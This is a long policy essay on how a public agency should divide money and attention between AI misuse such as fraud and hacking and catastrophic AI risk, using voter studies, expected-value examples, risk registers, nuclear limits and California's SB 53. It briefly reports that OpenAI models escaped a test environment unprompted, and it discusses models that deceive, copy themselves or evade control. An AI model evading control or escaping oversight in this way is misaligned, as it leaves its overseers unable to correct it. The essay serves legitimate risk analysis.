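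An analysis can easily leave out losses that nobody can quantify, as happened in one of the books Wiener reviewed. In *Catastrophe*, the judge Richard Posner used cost-benefit analysis to argue for more protection against extreme risks, but he put no value on the losses from abrupt climate change because he felt unable to assign it a probability. An official who adds up the losses in such an analysis in effect counts the missing ones as zero.

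### Do voters punish prevention?

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in 3,141 American counties from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood protection, and allowed for lasting differences between counties and national swings in each election. The president's party gained votes where it had spent more on relief, but preparedness spending made no difference to its vote on average. Yet by their estimate, each dollar of preparedness spending prevented about $15 of damage, more than $7 of it within a single election cycle.

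Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons why voters reward disaster relief more than prevention. Relief often reaches people as a direct payment, while nobody can see the damage that a flood wall prevented. By the time the flood comes, the president who paid for the wall may have left office.

Later research conflicts with the conclusion that voters prefer relief. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) describes a survey of 3,000 Americans that Nicholas Short, Martin Gilens and Tali Mendelberg conducted in 2021 and followed up in 2023. When people had to choose, 69% preferred prevention and 20% preferred relief. Most also supported spending more on prevention even if it required a sacrifice such as higher taxes.

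Both results could be right, since someone who favours prevention in a survey may not notice on election day who paid for it. Some of the neglect may also come from politicians' mistaken beliefs about voters. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically assume that voters care more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one. All this evidence concerns familiar dangers such as floods, and voters may treat an unprecedented danger differently.

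### What people believe about rare disasters

The essay *Availability* describes a 1978 study in which people thought accidents killed about as many Americans as disease did, when disease killed about sixteen times as many. They probably made this mistake because people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

Personal experience can mislead in the opposite direction. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* summarises experiments in which people choose repeatedly between a fixed option and a gamble. When one of the gamble's outcomes has less than a 20% chance, people choose as if it were less likely than it is. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* explains that the effect is largest when people have little experience, because they probably haven't seen the rare event yet. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is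 a 74% chance that someone exposed to that risk for 30 years will never have seen it happen.

The review *High impact low probability events* reports that people often neglect rare disasters before they happen and overestimate similar ones afterwards. People also do not seem to think extinction very unlikely. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies, in which the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. The researchers asked for percentages, which can raise estimates enormously, so these answers may be too high.

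Even so, 251 Americans ranked preventing extinction sixth out of eight public issues, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness and, narrowly, law and order. In another sample, the median American thought the chance of extinction would have to reach 30% before preventing it should be the top priority.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 people, they first asked half the participants how likely the death of a whole city would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority. This lowered the median threshold for making extinction the top priority from 20% to 9.5%, but didn't make people rank extinction higher against issues such as health care. In another experiment, with 568 people, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value didn't change priorities either, though it lowered the median estimate of the chance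 of extinction from 12% to 5%.

Misjudged probabilities therefore seem to explain little of the low ranking. People may doubt that the money would work, or care more about present suffering, and neither is obviously a mistake. In one of the studies, the median American also wanted the world to spend 11% of its income on preventing extinction and guessed that it was spending 2%, so these people considered prevention underfunded even though they did not rank it first.

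People tend to leave future generations out when they compare catastrophes. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked British participants to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Of those who ranked the outcomes in that order from best to worst, only 23% thought going from 80% dead to everyone dead was worse than going from no deaths to 80% dead. The share rose to 50% when the researchers reminded people of the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they described a very good future for the survivors' descendants. Someone can reasonably give most weight to the people who would die, but an agency that cares about future generations can't rely on public pressure to represent them.

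### Late evidence and irreversible losses

Wiener argues that the best case for acting in advance is the inability to learn from experience, rather than uncertainty itself. The agency can learn from failed measures against fraud, but not from a failure that destroys society.

When a loss would be irreversible, it is also worth giving something up to keep other options open. Rheinberger and Treich trace this "irreversibility effect" to a 1974 article by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. A hypothetical two-period example shows that the effect holds even for someone who is not averse to risk.

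Suppose a government must decide whether to allow the release of an AI system that nobody can recall afterwards. The system brings a benefit of 10 in the first period. In the second it brings another 10 if it is safe, but causes a loss of 150 if it is dangerous, which has a 10% chance. If the government waits, researchers will discover by the end of the first period whether the system is safe. The expected values are

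release now: 10 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 150 = 4

never release: 0

wait, then release only if safe: 0.9 × 10 = 9

An official who compares only immediate release with a permanent ban will choose release. Waiting is better than release by 5, even though it gives up the whole benefit of the first period. Waiting beats immediate release whenever the chance of danger is above about 6.7%, while a permanent ban beats immediate release only when that chance is above 12.5%.

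If the government could recall the system at the end of the first period, it could release the system now, learn whether it was safe, and withdraw it if necessary. That plan would be worth 10 + 9 = 19, so a reliable means of recall would be worth up to 10 to a government that would otherwise wait.

However, the argument for waiting depends on the research giving an answer. If it does so with probability r, and the government keeps the system off the market when there is no answer, waiting is worth 9r. That is less than immediate release is worth if r is below about 44%. If evidence can come only from the disaster itself, r is zero and waiting gains nothing.

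The two arguments from time therefore conflict, because someone who says that evidence will come too late cannot also justify a delay on the grounds that it will bring evidence. They would have to defend a permanent ban or fund research that can find evidence earlier.

### Why AI might be such a case

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, argues that it is unwise to wait for proof that AI is dangerous. Nobody knows how to make an AI system that surpasses humans behave as its developers intend, or when such a system will arrive, and laws, regulators and treaties can take years or decades to set up. Before ChatGPT, most AI researchers, including Bengio, thought its abilities were decades away. The companies racing to build more capable AI would also suffer only part of the harm from a catastrophe. Bengio concludes that anyone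 who says there is nothing to worry about needs very strong evidence.

Bengio responds to comparisons with Pascal's wager by citing a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave AI a 5% chance of causing harm on the scale of extinction, which is not a tiny probability. He agrees that such figures are not enough by themselves to determine policy. The rest of the argument is a good reason to start research and draft laws early, but it doesn't show how much to spend or which restrictions would work.

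Warnings in September 2026 made the case more urgent. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Franzen recounts that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, then gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers and countries to cooperate in pacing AI development, and wrote that AI could potentially take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months.

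Hubinger's figure is far above the 3% by 2100 that the median AI expert gave in the 2022 forecasting tournament. According to TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, Hubinger considered the risk from present models low but worried about AI that improves itself until it far surpasses humans. He thought Anthropic had no solution for controlling such a system and was not clearly on course to find one.

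Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, describes the estimate as the risk without proper safeguards, but the summary in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) omits that condition. The condition matters to the agency because a figure that assumes safeguards are missing overstates the danger in a world that adopts them, but may be a fair measure of what they could prevent.

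In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an outside check on Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophe from its models pursuing unintended goals was low. The reviewers thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing.

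If AI models are safe only because their abilities are limited, that safety is temporary. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR also judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A low risk today is therefore compatible with Hubinger's estimate for the decade, but METR's finding lends that estimate little support because it concerns existing models.

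### Is the tail neglected in 2026?

It is hard to argue that the press neglects tail risks. After the September warnings, Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University told ABC News that the media hype about existential risk was out of proportion to its likelihood. Public opinion also moved quickly, and Franzen quotes the journalist Joe Weisenthal describing the September poll as "a year's worth of changing attitudes about AI in one week". Most respondents in that poll were worried about rare catastrophes, which Wiener expected to worry experts more than the public.

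Despite the attention, President Trump and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, initially dismissed the fears. The law also still treats the two kinds of danger very differently. Fraud and hacking have long been crimes that police and courts handle, but in June 2026 the US government's AI institute, renamed in 2025, did not yet have a permanent basis in law. That month a House committee advanced a bill to give it one and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

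Public spending is harder to compare. Britain's October plan for AI appears to allot more than twice as much to catastrophic risks as to countering hacking. But part of that money goes to the AI Security Institute, which also studies criminal misuse, so its budget and staff can't be assigned wholly to either category. The plan also leaves out ordinary policing.

Spending on ordinary policing is much larger. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $11.5 billion for the FBI alone. That sum covers work against gangs, spies and terrorists as well as financial fraud, so it doesn't give the budget for fighting fraud either.

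A smaller budget for tail risks would not by itself prove neglect, because the expected harm may also be smaller. Suppose AI has a 0.1% chance of killing all 340 million Americans by 2100, which is close to the sceptical forecasters' figure for a broader set of catastrophes. The Department of Transportation values a life at $14.2 million, so the expected loss would be $4.8 trillion, or about $64 billion a year over 75 years. That is three times the online crime losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025, but a third of the highest official estimate of consumer fraud.

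Catastrophic AI risk may therefore deserve attention on the same scale as fraud, even at a sceptic's estimate of its probability. Whether it deserves as much money depends on how much of each loss the money would prevent. The evidence for 2026 supports only a narrow claim of neglect. The public and the press have noticed the danger, but the institutions that deal with it are newer and less secure than those that deal with crime.

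### Objections and replies

Sceptics may suspect that the warnings serve the companies that issue them. A product that might take over the world sounds powerful, and costly safety rules could keep out smaller rivals. The companies' conduct encourages this suspicion. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier, despite Amodei's calls to slow down.

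But a company may also speed up because it fears that a rival will overtake it, as in the race Bengio describes, so its speed is weak evidence about the danger. Coxon resigned, and Hubinger's statement did little to promote Anthropic. Bengio adds that the technology lobby has weakened or blocked attempts to regulate AI in many countries. Outside evidence is the best answer to doubts about motive. METR's reviews provide some, but they support the warnings only in part.

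Precautions can also harm people. If an AI system that would speed up medical research is delayed, patients may die, and those deaths are irreversible too. Wiener notes that an attempt to deflect an asteroid could break it into pieces that are more likely to hit the Earth. Sunstein (2005), in *The Availability Heuristic, Intuitive Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Climate Change*, adds that some risks stand out much more than others, so people can easily miss the ones that a precaution creates.

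Bengio accepts that a cure for cancer might come a little later, and thinks avoiding a catastrophe would justify the delay. That judgement depends on how long the delay lasts and how much risk it removes. In the two-period example, if the lost benefit in the first period were 16 instead of 10, immediate release would be worth 10 and waiting would be worth 9. Wiener advises looking for measures that reduce several risks together, such as secure computers, which would not delay anyone's treatment.

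The hardest objection to answer is that anyone can defend any speculation by saying "by then it will be too late". As Wiener points out, the lower the probability an agency is willing to consider, the more catastrophes people can imagine. If 1,000 people each described a different one and asked for £50 million, the agency would need £50 billion, and it could not reject any of them for lack of evidence.

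Advocates can reply that the agency should ask each of them how the catastrophe would happen, which steps researchers can test now, and what result would reduce the concern. The case for AI risk does fairly well on the first two questions. Researchers can test whether a system hacks, deceives or evades control, and OpenAI's models have already escaped a test environment without anyone telling them to. The third question is harder, because a system that hid its aims would also pass many tests. But the concerned forecasters in the 2023 project said they would be reassured by years of progress without AI that can copy itself and avoid being shut down.

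## Dividing money and attention between the two

An agency that accepts much of both arguments still has to divide its budget between the two programmes. Economists' standard advice is to follow the marginal rule, which gives each additional unit of money to the programme where it prevents more expected harm, until the last unit in each prevents the same amount. The rule also applies to officials' time.

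Suppose fraud and hacking will cause £2 billion of harm next year, while the expected harm from a catastrophe is £20 billion. The agency has £500 million to spend, in blocks of £100 million. It uses the best measures first, so each further block in either area prevents about half as much harm as the one before.

| Block | Harm prevented if spent on misuse | Harm prevented if spent on catastrophe |
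|---|---|---|
| First | £500 million | £600 million |
| Second | £250 million | £300 million |
| Third | £125 million | £150 million |
| Fourth | £60 million | £75 million |
| Fifth | £30 million | £40 million |

The five most useful blocks are the first three for catastrophe and the first two for misuse. Together they prevent £1.8 billion of harm. Spending everything on the catastrophe would prevent less than £1.2 billion, even though it is ten times as large a danger as misuse, because the last blocks would prevent so little harm.

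The split also changes much less than the probability estimate does. If the catastrophe is ten times less likely than estimated, every figure in its column falls to a tenth, and the agency should put four blocks into misuse and one into catastrophe. If it is ten times more likely, the agency should do the reverse. A hundredfold difference in the probability therefore moves only three of the five blocks.

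This depends on returns falling steeply in both areas. If every block prevented as much harm as the first, the whole budget would go to one area. Some projects also achieve nothing until they are complete. Suppose a vaccine factory costs three blocks and prevents £1.5 billion of harm once finished. An official who judged one block at a time would never start it, but the factory prevents £500 million of harm per block, as much as the best spending on misuse.

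The marginal rule can also favour a small, little-funded programme. Mengesha accepts that prevention still dominates expected-value calculations for existential risk, but argues that extra effort may now achieve more in responding to failures, since even prevention that works 99% of the time will miss some. Companies and governments have worked mostly on testing models and restricting their use, and little on deciding who would do what in a crisis. This is a plausible use of the rule, though nobody has measured what extra effort would achieve in either area.

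### When projects are too large to judge one at a time

The marginal rule is simplest when funding one programme does not change the value of the others. That assumption is safe for a few hundred million pounds but fails for sums such as the 15.8% of GDP in Jones's estimate, as Martin and Pindyck (2015) show with a small example in *Averting Catastrophes*.

Two catastrophes will certainly happen at a known future date unless society averts them, and each would halve consumption. Consumption is 1 today, so it will be a quarter if both happen. Society can avert either one by giving up 35% of its consumption, both today and at the later date. With risk aversion η = 2, welfare is

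W = −(1/consumption today + 1/consumption later)

and a number closer to zero is better.

| Choice | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Society would pay at most 40% of consumption to avert one catastrophe, because consumption of 0.6 today and 0.3 later also gives a welfare of −5. It would pay at most 60% to avert both. An official who judged each project separately would approve both, since each costs 35% and is worth 40%, but society does best by averting exactly one.

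The second project is worth less once society has paid for the first. With one catastrophe averted, consumption will fall by half instead of three-quarters, and people would give up only a third of their remaining consumption to avert the other. The second project costs 35%, slightly more than they would give up. This calculation already favors the second project, because it takes the 35% from the consumption that remains after the first. If the second project cost 35% of the original consumption, averting both catastrophes would leave society with 0.30 in each period and a welfare of −6.67, which is worse than doing nothing.

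Other dangers can also raise the value of protection. Society would pay 33% to avert a catastrophe if it were the only one, and 40% if a second were also coming. Nuclear and climate risks are therefore a reason to value protection against an AI catastrophe more highly, unless society is already paying to remove them.

In Martin and Pindyck's full model, catastrophes strike at random and can recur. Let w be the share of consumption that people would pay to avert a catastrophe and τ the share that it costs. Converted into satisfaction, the benefit and the cost are

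B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1

K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

If society is going to avert catastrophe 1, it should also avert catastrophe 2 only if

B₂/K₂ > 1 + B₁

Suppose people would pay 60% to avert the first danger and 20% to avert the second, averting the second costs 10%, and η is 3. Then B₁ is 5.25 and B₂/K₂ is about 2.4, far below the required 6.25. Society should leave the second danger alone, even though averting it would be worth twice the cost if it were the only danger.

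Many small projects can have the same effect as a few large ones. If averting each of a long list of catastrophes costs 1.5% of consumption and brings a benefit worth 2%, society should avert 17 of them when η is 2, but only six when η is 4. Martin and Pindyck also describe a case with three catastrophes in which the best plan is to avert the other two and accept the worst.

These results matter more to a finance ministry than to the agency. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis still works when projects are small compared with the economy and there are not too many of them. A government choosing among programmes for AI, climate and pandemics that each cost several per cent of GDP has to compare combinations of them.

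The model can also include catastrophes that share a remedy. If one project costing 35% averted both catastrophes in the example, welfare would be −3.08, far better than any other choice.

### Measures that serve both aims

Some measures against bad actors also reduce the risk of catastrophes that nobody intends.

| Measure | Effect on misuse | Effect on catastrophes without a bad actor |
|---|---|---|
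| Securing model weights | Keeps thieves from copying a model and removing its safeguards | Makes it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere |
| Outside testing | Finds abilities that criminals could use | Finds models that deceive people or evade control |
| Incident reporting | Reveals new methods of attack | Reveals failures that had no attacker |
| Pandemic preparedness | Limits an engineered epidemic | Limits a natural or accidental one |
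| Blocking scam payments | Reduces fraud | None |
| Research on detecting hidden aims in AI models | Little | Makes loss of control less likely |
| Racing to build advanced AI before rivals | May keep a hostile group from getting there first | Leaves less time to find and fix dangerous faults |

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires the largest developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how they protect unreleased model weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs) from insiders as well as outsiders. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include injuries caused by stolen weights and injuries caused by a model that escapes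 control, so officials can learn of the harm before they know whether there was an attacker. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the emergency office must send the state legislature and the governor a yearly anonymized summary.

Pandemic preparedness is the clearest case, because one of the risks it reduces has a long record. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), a pandemic caused by an unknown germ has a 5–25% chance within five years. If the chance of an engineered epidemic were 0.1% over the same period, the natural pandemic would be at least 50 times as likely. Shulman and Thornley argued from the cost of COVID-19 that vaccine research and stockpiles of protective equipment could pay for themselves without counting engineered epidemics. The agency would need the disputed chance of an engineered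 epidemic only to decide how far to prepare for a germ much deadlier than a natural one.

A government that gives each aim to a separate office can miss shared benefits. In the first example, suppose a block spent on outside testing would prevent £100 million of harm from misuse and £100 million from catastrophe. The misuse office would reject it because its second block prevents £250 million, and the catastrophe office would reject it because its third block prevents £150 million. A single agency would count the whole £200 million and fund the testing instead of the catastrophe office's third block.

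### Fear of misuse as a reason to race

The two aims conflict most sharply over how fast to build advanced AI. *The Cruel Trade-Off Between AI Misuse and AI X-risk Concerns*, a forum post by simeon_c (2023), explains why someone who fears misuse might race. Whoever controls a sufficiently powerful AI system could control everyone else, so the head of a laboratory who distrusts its rivals will want to finish first. Weaker systems might also let many people make biological weapons before anyone has an AI system strong enough to stop such attacks, which is a reason to build the defensive system quickly. Since users keep finding ways around a model's safeguards, the laboratory may also prefer to develop its models fast in private and release as little as possible.

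Racing makes accidents more likely, because developers have less time to understand their models and more reason to fix faults in the easiest way. A company can limit misuse by restricting access to a model, but that does not protect it from a model that is itself dangerous. The post describes racing as an exception, since most other measures, such as audits and licences, help prevent both accidents and misuse. Its author wrote it quickly and was more confident of the general claim than of the details.

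One reply to such a developer is that the race is suicidal. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubted in the comments that this would persuade anyone, because a developer may believe that someone else would probably cause the catastrophe anyway. By his illustrative figures, the developer might conclude that moving faster raises the chance of catastrophe by 0.03 percentage points for each percentage point it adds to the developer's share of the future. Racing would then look worthwhile to any developer who thinks that a future under its rivals would be worse than one under itself by more than 3% of the loss from a catastrophe.

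That calculation takes the rivals' speed as given. Every developer can make the same calculation, and together they may create a risk that none of them would have chosen. Christiano therefore preferred to argue to governments and the public that they should not tolerate a 10% chance of an AI takeover, or probably even 1%. By the same reasoning, a public agency should count a subsidy to keep the country's developers ahead of a hostile state as a measure against misuse that also adds to catastrophic risk. How much it adds depends on whether the other state speeds up in response.

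### One grid for every national risk

Governments already compare very different dangers on a common scale. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the public version of an internal assessment of the most serious risks to the country. It covers 95 risks, including terrorist attacks, floods, power grid failures and cyberattacks. Officials score each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, and plot it on a grid.

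| Likelihood score | Chance of happening in the period |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

Officials must state a probability in the register for dangers they might otherwise describe only in words, and panels of outside experts then challenge the assessments. A reader can see on one page that the government considers a pandemic more likely and more harmful than many familiar emergencies.

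According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, the shared scale allows like-for-like comparison. But it measures likelihood over two years for malicious risks and five for all others, because malicious threats change faster, so the comparison works only if the reader corrects for the difference. An event with a 2% chance each year has a 4% chance over two years and a 9.6% chance over five, so it would score 3 as an attack and 4 as an accident.

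Officials score each risk on a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. This gives hospitals and councils something definite to plan for, but the excluded extremes can account for most of the expected harm. In the earlier power-law example with an exponent of 1.1, the worst 1% of attacks caused 66% of the deaths.

A single scenario can also be the wrong one. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that pandemic influenza was at the top of Britain's register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread. The plans failed even though the register had listed the right kind of danger.

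Dangers without a record may never reach the grid. An older guide to the assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, let officials leave out a risk if they put its chance below one in 100,000 over the next one to two years, or if there was not enough evidence to assess it. The second ground gives an unknown danger the same place in the ranking as a negligible one. (The guide also wrote the limit as 0.00001%, which is one in ten million.)

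AI itself is not on the grid. The government treats it as a "chronic" risk, a long-term pressure like climate change, and assesses it by a separate method. Officials do consider how AI worsens other risks, for example by making cyberattacks faster and easier. In February 2026 someone asked the Cabinet Office whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the existing register already referred to the challenges of AI as a chronic risk, according to the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Misuse of AI fits under existing headings such as cyberattacks and terrorism, but a sudden loss of control has no heading of its own.

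### How a grid can reverse the order

Risk matrices, which rate hazards on a grid of likelihood and impact, have faults even when every score is accurate. Cox (2008) examined their mathematics in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of Cox's examples, in which a matrix from an American military standard ranks two fuel leaks in the wrong order.

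Suppose the top band for impact starts at £10 billion. One event has a 0.21% chance of causing a £10 billion loss, and another has a 0.19% chance of causing a £1 trillion loss. Both score 5 for impact, but the first scores 2 for likelihood and the second only 1. The matrix therefore ranks the first event higher, although the second event's expected loss is about 90 times as large.

Cox found that a risk matrix can do worse than random choice when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe, which is roughly the pattern the agency faces. For example, an office might score likelihood and damage from 0 to 1, and call a risk "medium" if either score is above 0.5 and "low" otherwise.

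| Risk | Likelihood | Damage | Product | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |
| Engineered epidemic | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.035 | Medium |
| Attack on hospital computers | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |

The attack on hospitals has four times the expected damage of either of the others and gets the lowest rating.

Finer bands would reduce these errors, but they would not show how much harm a further pound would prevent, which the marginal rule requires. Cox concluded that an organisation cannot allocate resources effectively using a matrix's categories.

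### Limits on risk in nuclear safety

Instead of ranking dangers, a regulator can set a level of risk that an activity should not exceed. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, or ONR, gives its inspectors two such levels for each kind of harm. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, contains these figures for accidents:

| Harm from radiation accidents | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
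|---|---|---|
| Death of a given person | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1 million a year |
| 100 or more deaths, immediate or eventual | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |

The levels guide inspectors and have no legal status of their own. The law requires operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. As the ONR explains in its guidance on regulatory decisions, an operator must take a further precaution unless the money, time or trouble involved would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This cost-benefit test is deliberately weighted towards safety.

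The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, has a goal that an average person living near a nuclear plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. If other accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, the plant may add an annual risk of one in 2 million. The comparison makes an unfamiliar danger easier to understand, but it covers only the risk to each individual. A plant that might kill a single neighbour and one that might kill a whole town could pose the same risk to each resident. Britain's second row accounts for deaths that happen together, though it puts 100 deaths and 100,000 in the same category.

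Such limits would be very demanding if applied to AI. Jones's benchmark of 1% over two decades is about one in 2,000 a year, 50 times the level at which the ONR considers a risk of 100 deaths unacceptable. Even a sceptic's estimate of 0.1% by 2100 is about one in 75,000 a year, which is also above that level. The comparison is rough, because the ONR's figure is for a single site and the AI estimates are for a whole technology. Still, people who call the risk from AI small often mean a much larger risk than a nuclear regulator would.

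A risk limit is less useful when operators can't reliably calculate the risk. A nuclear operator can analyse its pumps and valves, and inspectors can check the analysis. An AI developer that had to show a yearly risk below one in 100,000 would have to rely largely on its own judgement, and could choose assumptions that produce a pass. ONR's draft partly addresses this problem by allowing inspectors to concentrate on the hazard, meaning how much damage the installation could do, when the hazard is high or knowledge of the risk is uncertain. For AI, this would mean stricter controls on models with more dangerous abilities, whether or not anyone could estimate the likelihood of a disaster.

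The ONR warns that an overly pessimistic analysis of a severe accident may also lead people to conclude wrongly that no further measures would help, when a realistic analysis would have identified a worthwhile precaution.

### A legal definition of catastrophe

California's law puts misuse and loss of control under one threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do one of the following:

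- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

California's threshold is far lower than the millions of deaths that most writers on catastrophic risk have in mind. It also implies a plausible exchange rate between lives and money. Equating a billion dollars with 50 people values each person at $20 million, not far from the $14.2 million that the Department of Transportation uses for a life, although California counts serious injuries as well as deaths. The corresponding figure in the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues was only $100,000 per death.

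The words "single incident" exclude most of the harm that bad actors do today. A million frauds of $2,000 each would not count, although together they would cost $2 billion. A $2 billion cyberattack by a gang that closely directed an AI system also seems to fall outside the definition, because a human would be supervising the system. The law leaves such crimes to other statutes, so the agency cannot use its threshold to compare ordinary fraud with catastrophe. The threshold also does not distinguish 51 deaths from extinction.

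The law sets no maximum probability. Each large developer must define its own thresholds for dangerous abilities, publish them and follow its published plan. This lets companies and officials act without agreeing on a number, and makes a company's promises enforceable. But two companies could accept very different levels of risk and both comply.

### Planning by what a government can do

Officials can plan for a model's escape without knowing how likely it is. They can find out who would notice if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented cloud computers, which department would be in charge, and whether anyone has the legal power to shut the computers down. Mengesha and colleagues propose that governments base their plans on such questions, as defence planners already do.

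The planners start with a library of scenarios in four groups: loss of control, concentration of power, AI with biology, and AI with cyberattacks. Within each group they vary three features, such as whether anybody intends the harm, and look for a scenario that fits each combination. This should keep them from returning to whichever danger is most familiar. In an earlier American exercise, 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

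The next step is to list the capabilities a government might need, such as containing a model already in use or acting jointly with other countries. For each scenario, the raters judge whether each capability would help, whether the government could use it without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They also score its effectiveness and side effects. A government can then apply different decision rules to the same ratings. It might favour capabilities that help in many scenarios without backfiring, or only those indispensable in the worst scenarios.

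The pilot study covered 13 of 65 capabilities, and the research team rated each at most twice. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. When the team counted only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing deployed models, the highest, in 32%. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government with most of them might still fail. Existing institutions could partly handle the biological and cyber scenarios but were less ready for loss of control. Mengesha and colleagues treat these results as illustrative, which is right with so few raters.

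The method shows gaps that a probability cannot, such as an emergency power that nobody holds. It still requires some judgement about likelihood, because if every scenario counts equally, a capability that helps in ten far-fetched scenarios ranks above one that helps in five realistic ones. The ratings also contain no prices, and the library covers only severe crises, so the method cannot be used to divide a budget between catastrophes and everyday fraud.

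Some cheap work can come first. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking the government's contacts with AI companies and allied regulators. In the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic, governments built networks of such contacts only after the crisis had begun. Setting them up beforehand would take a larger share of officials' attention than of the budget.
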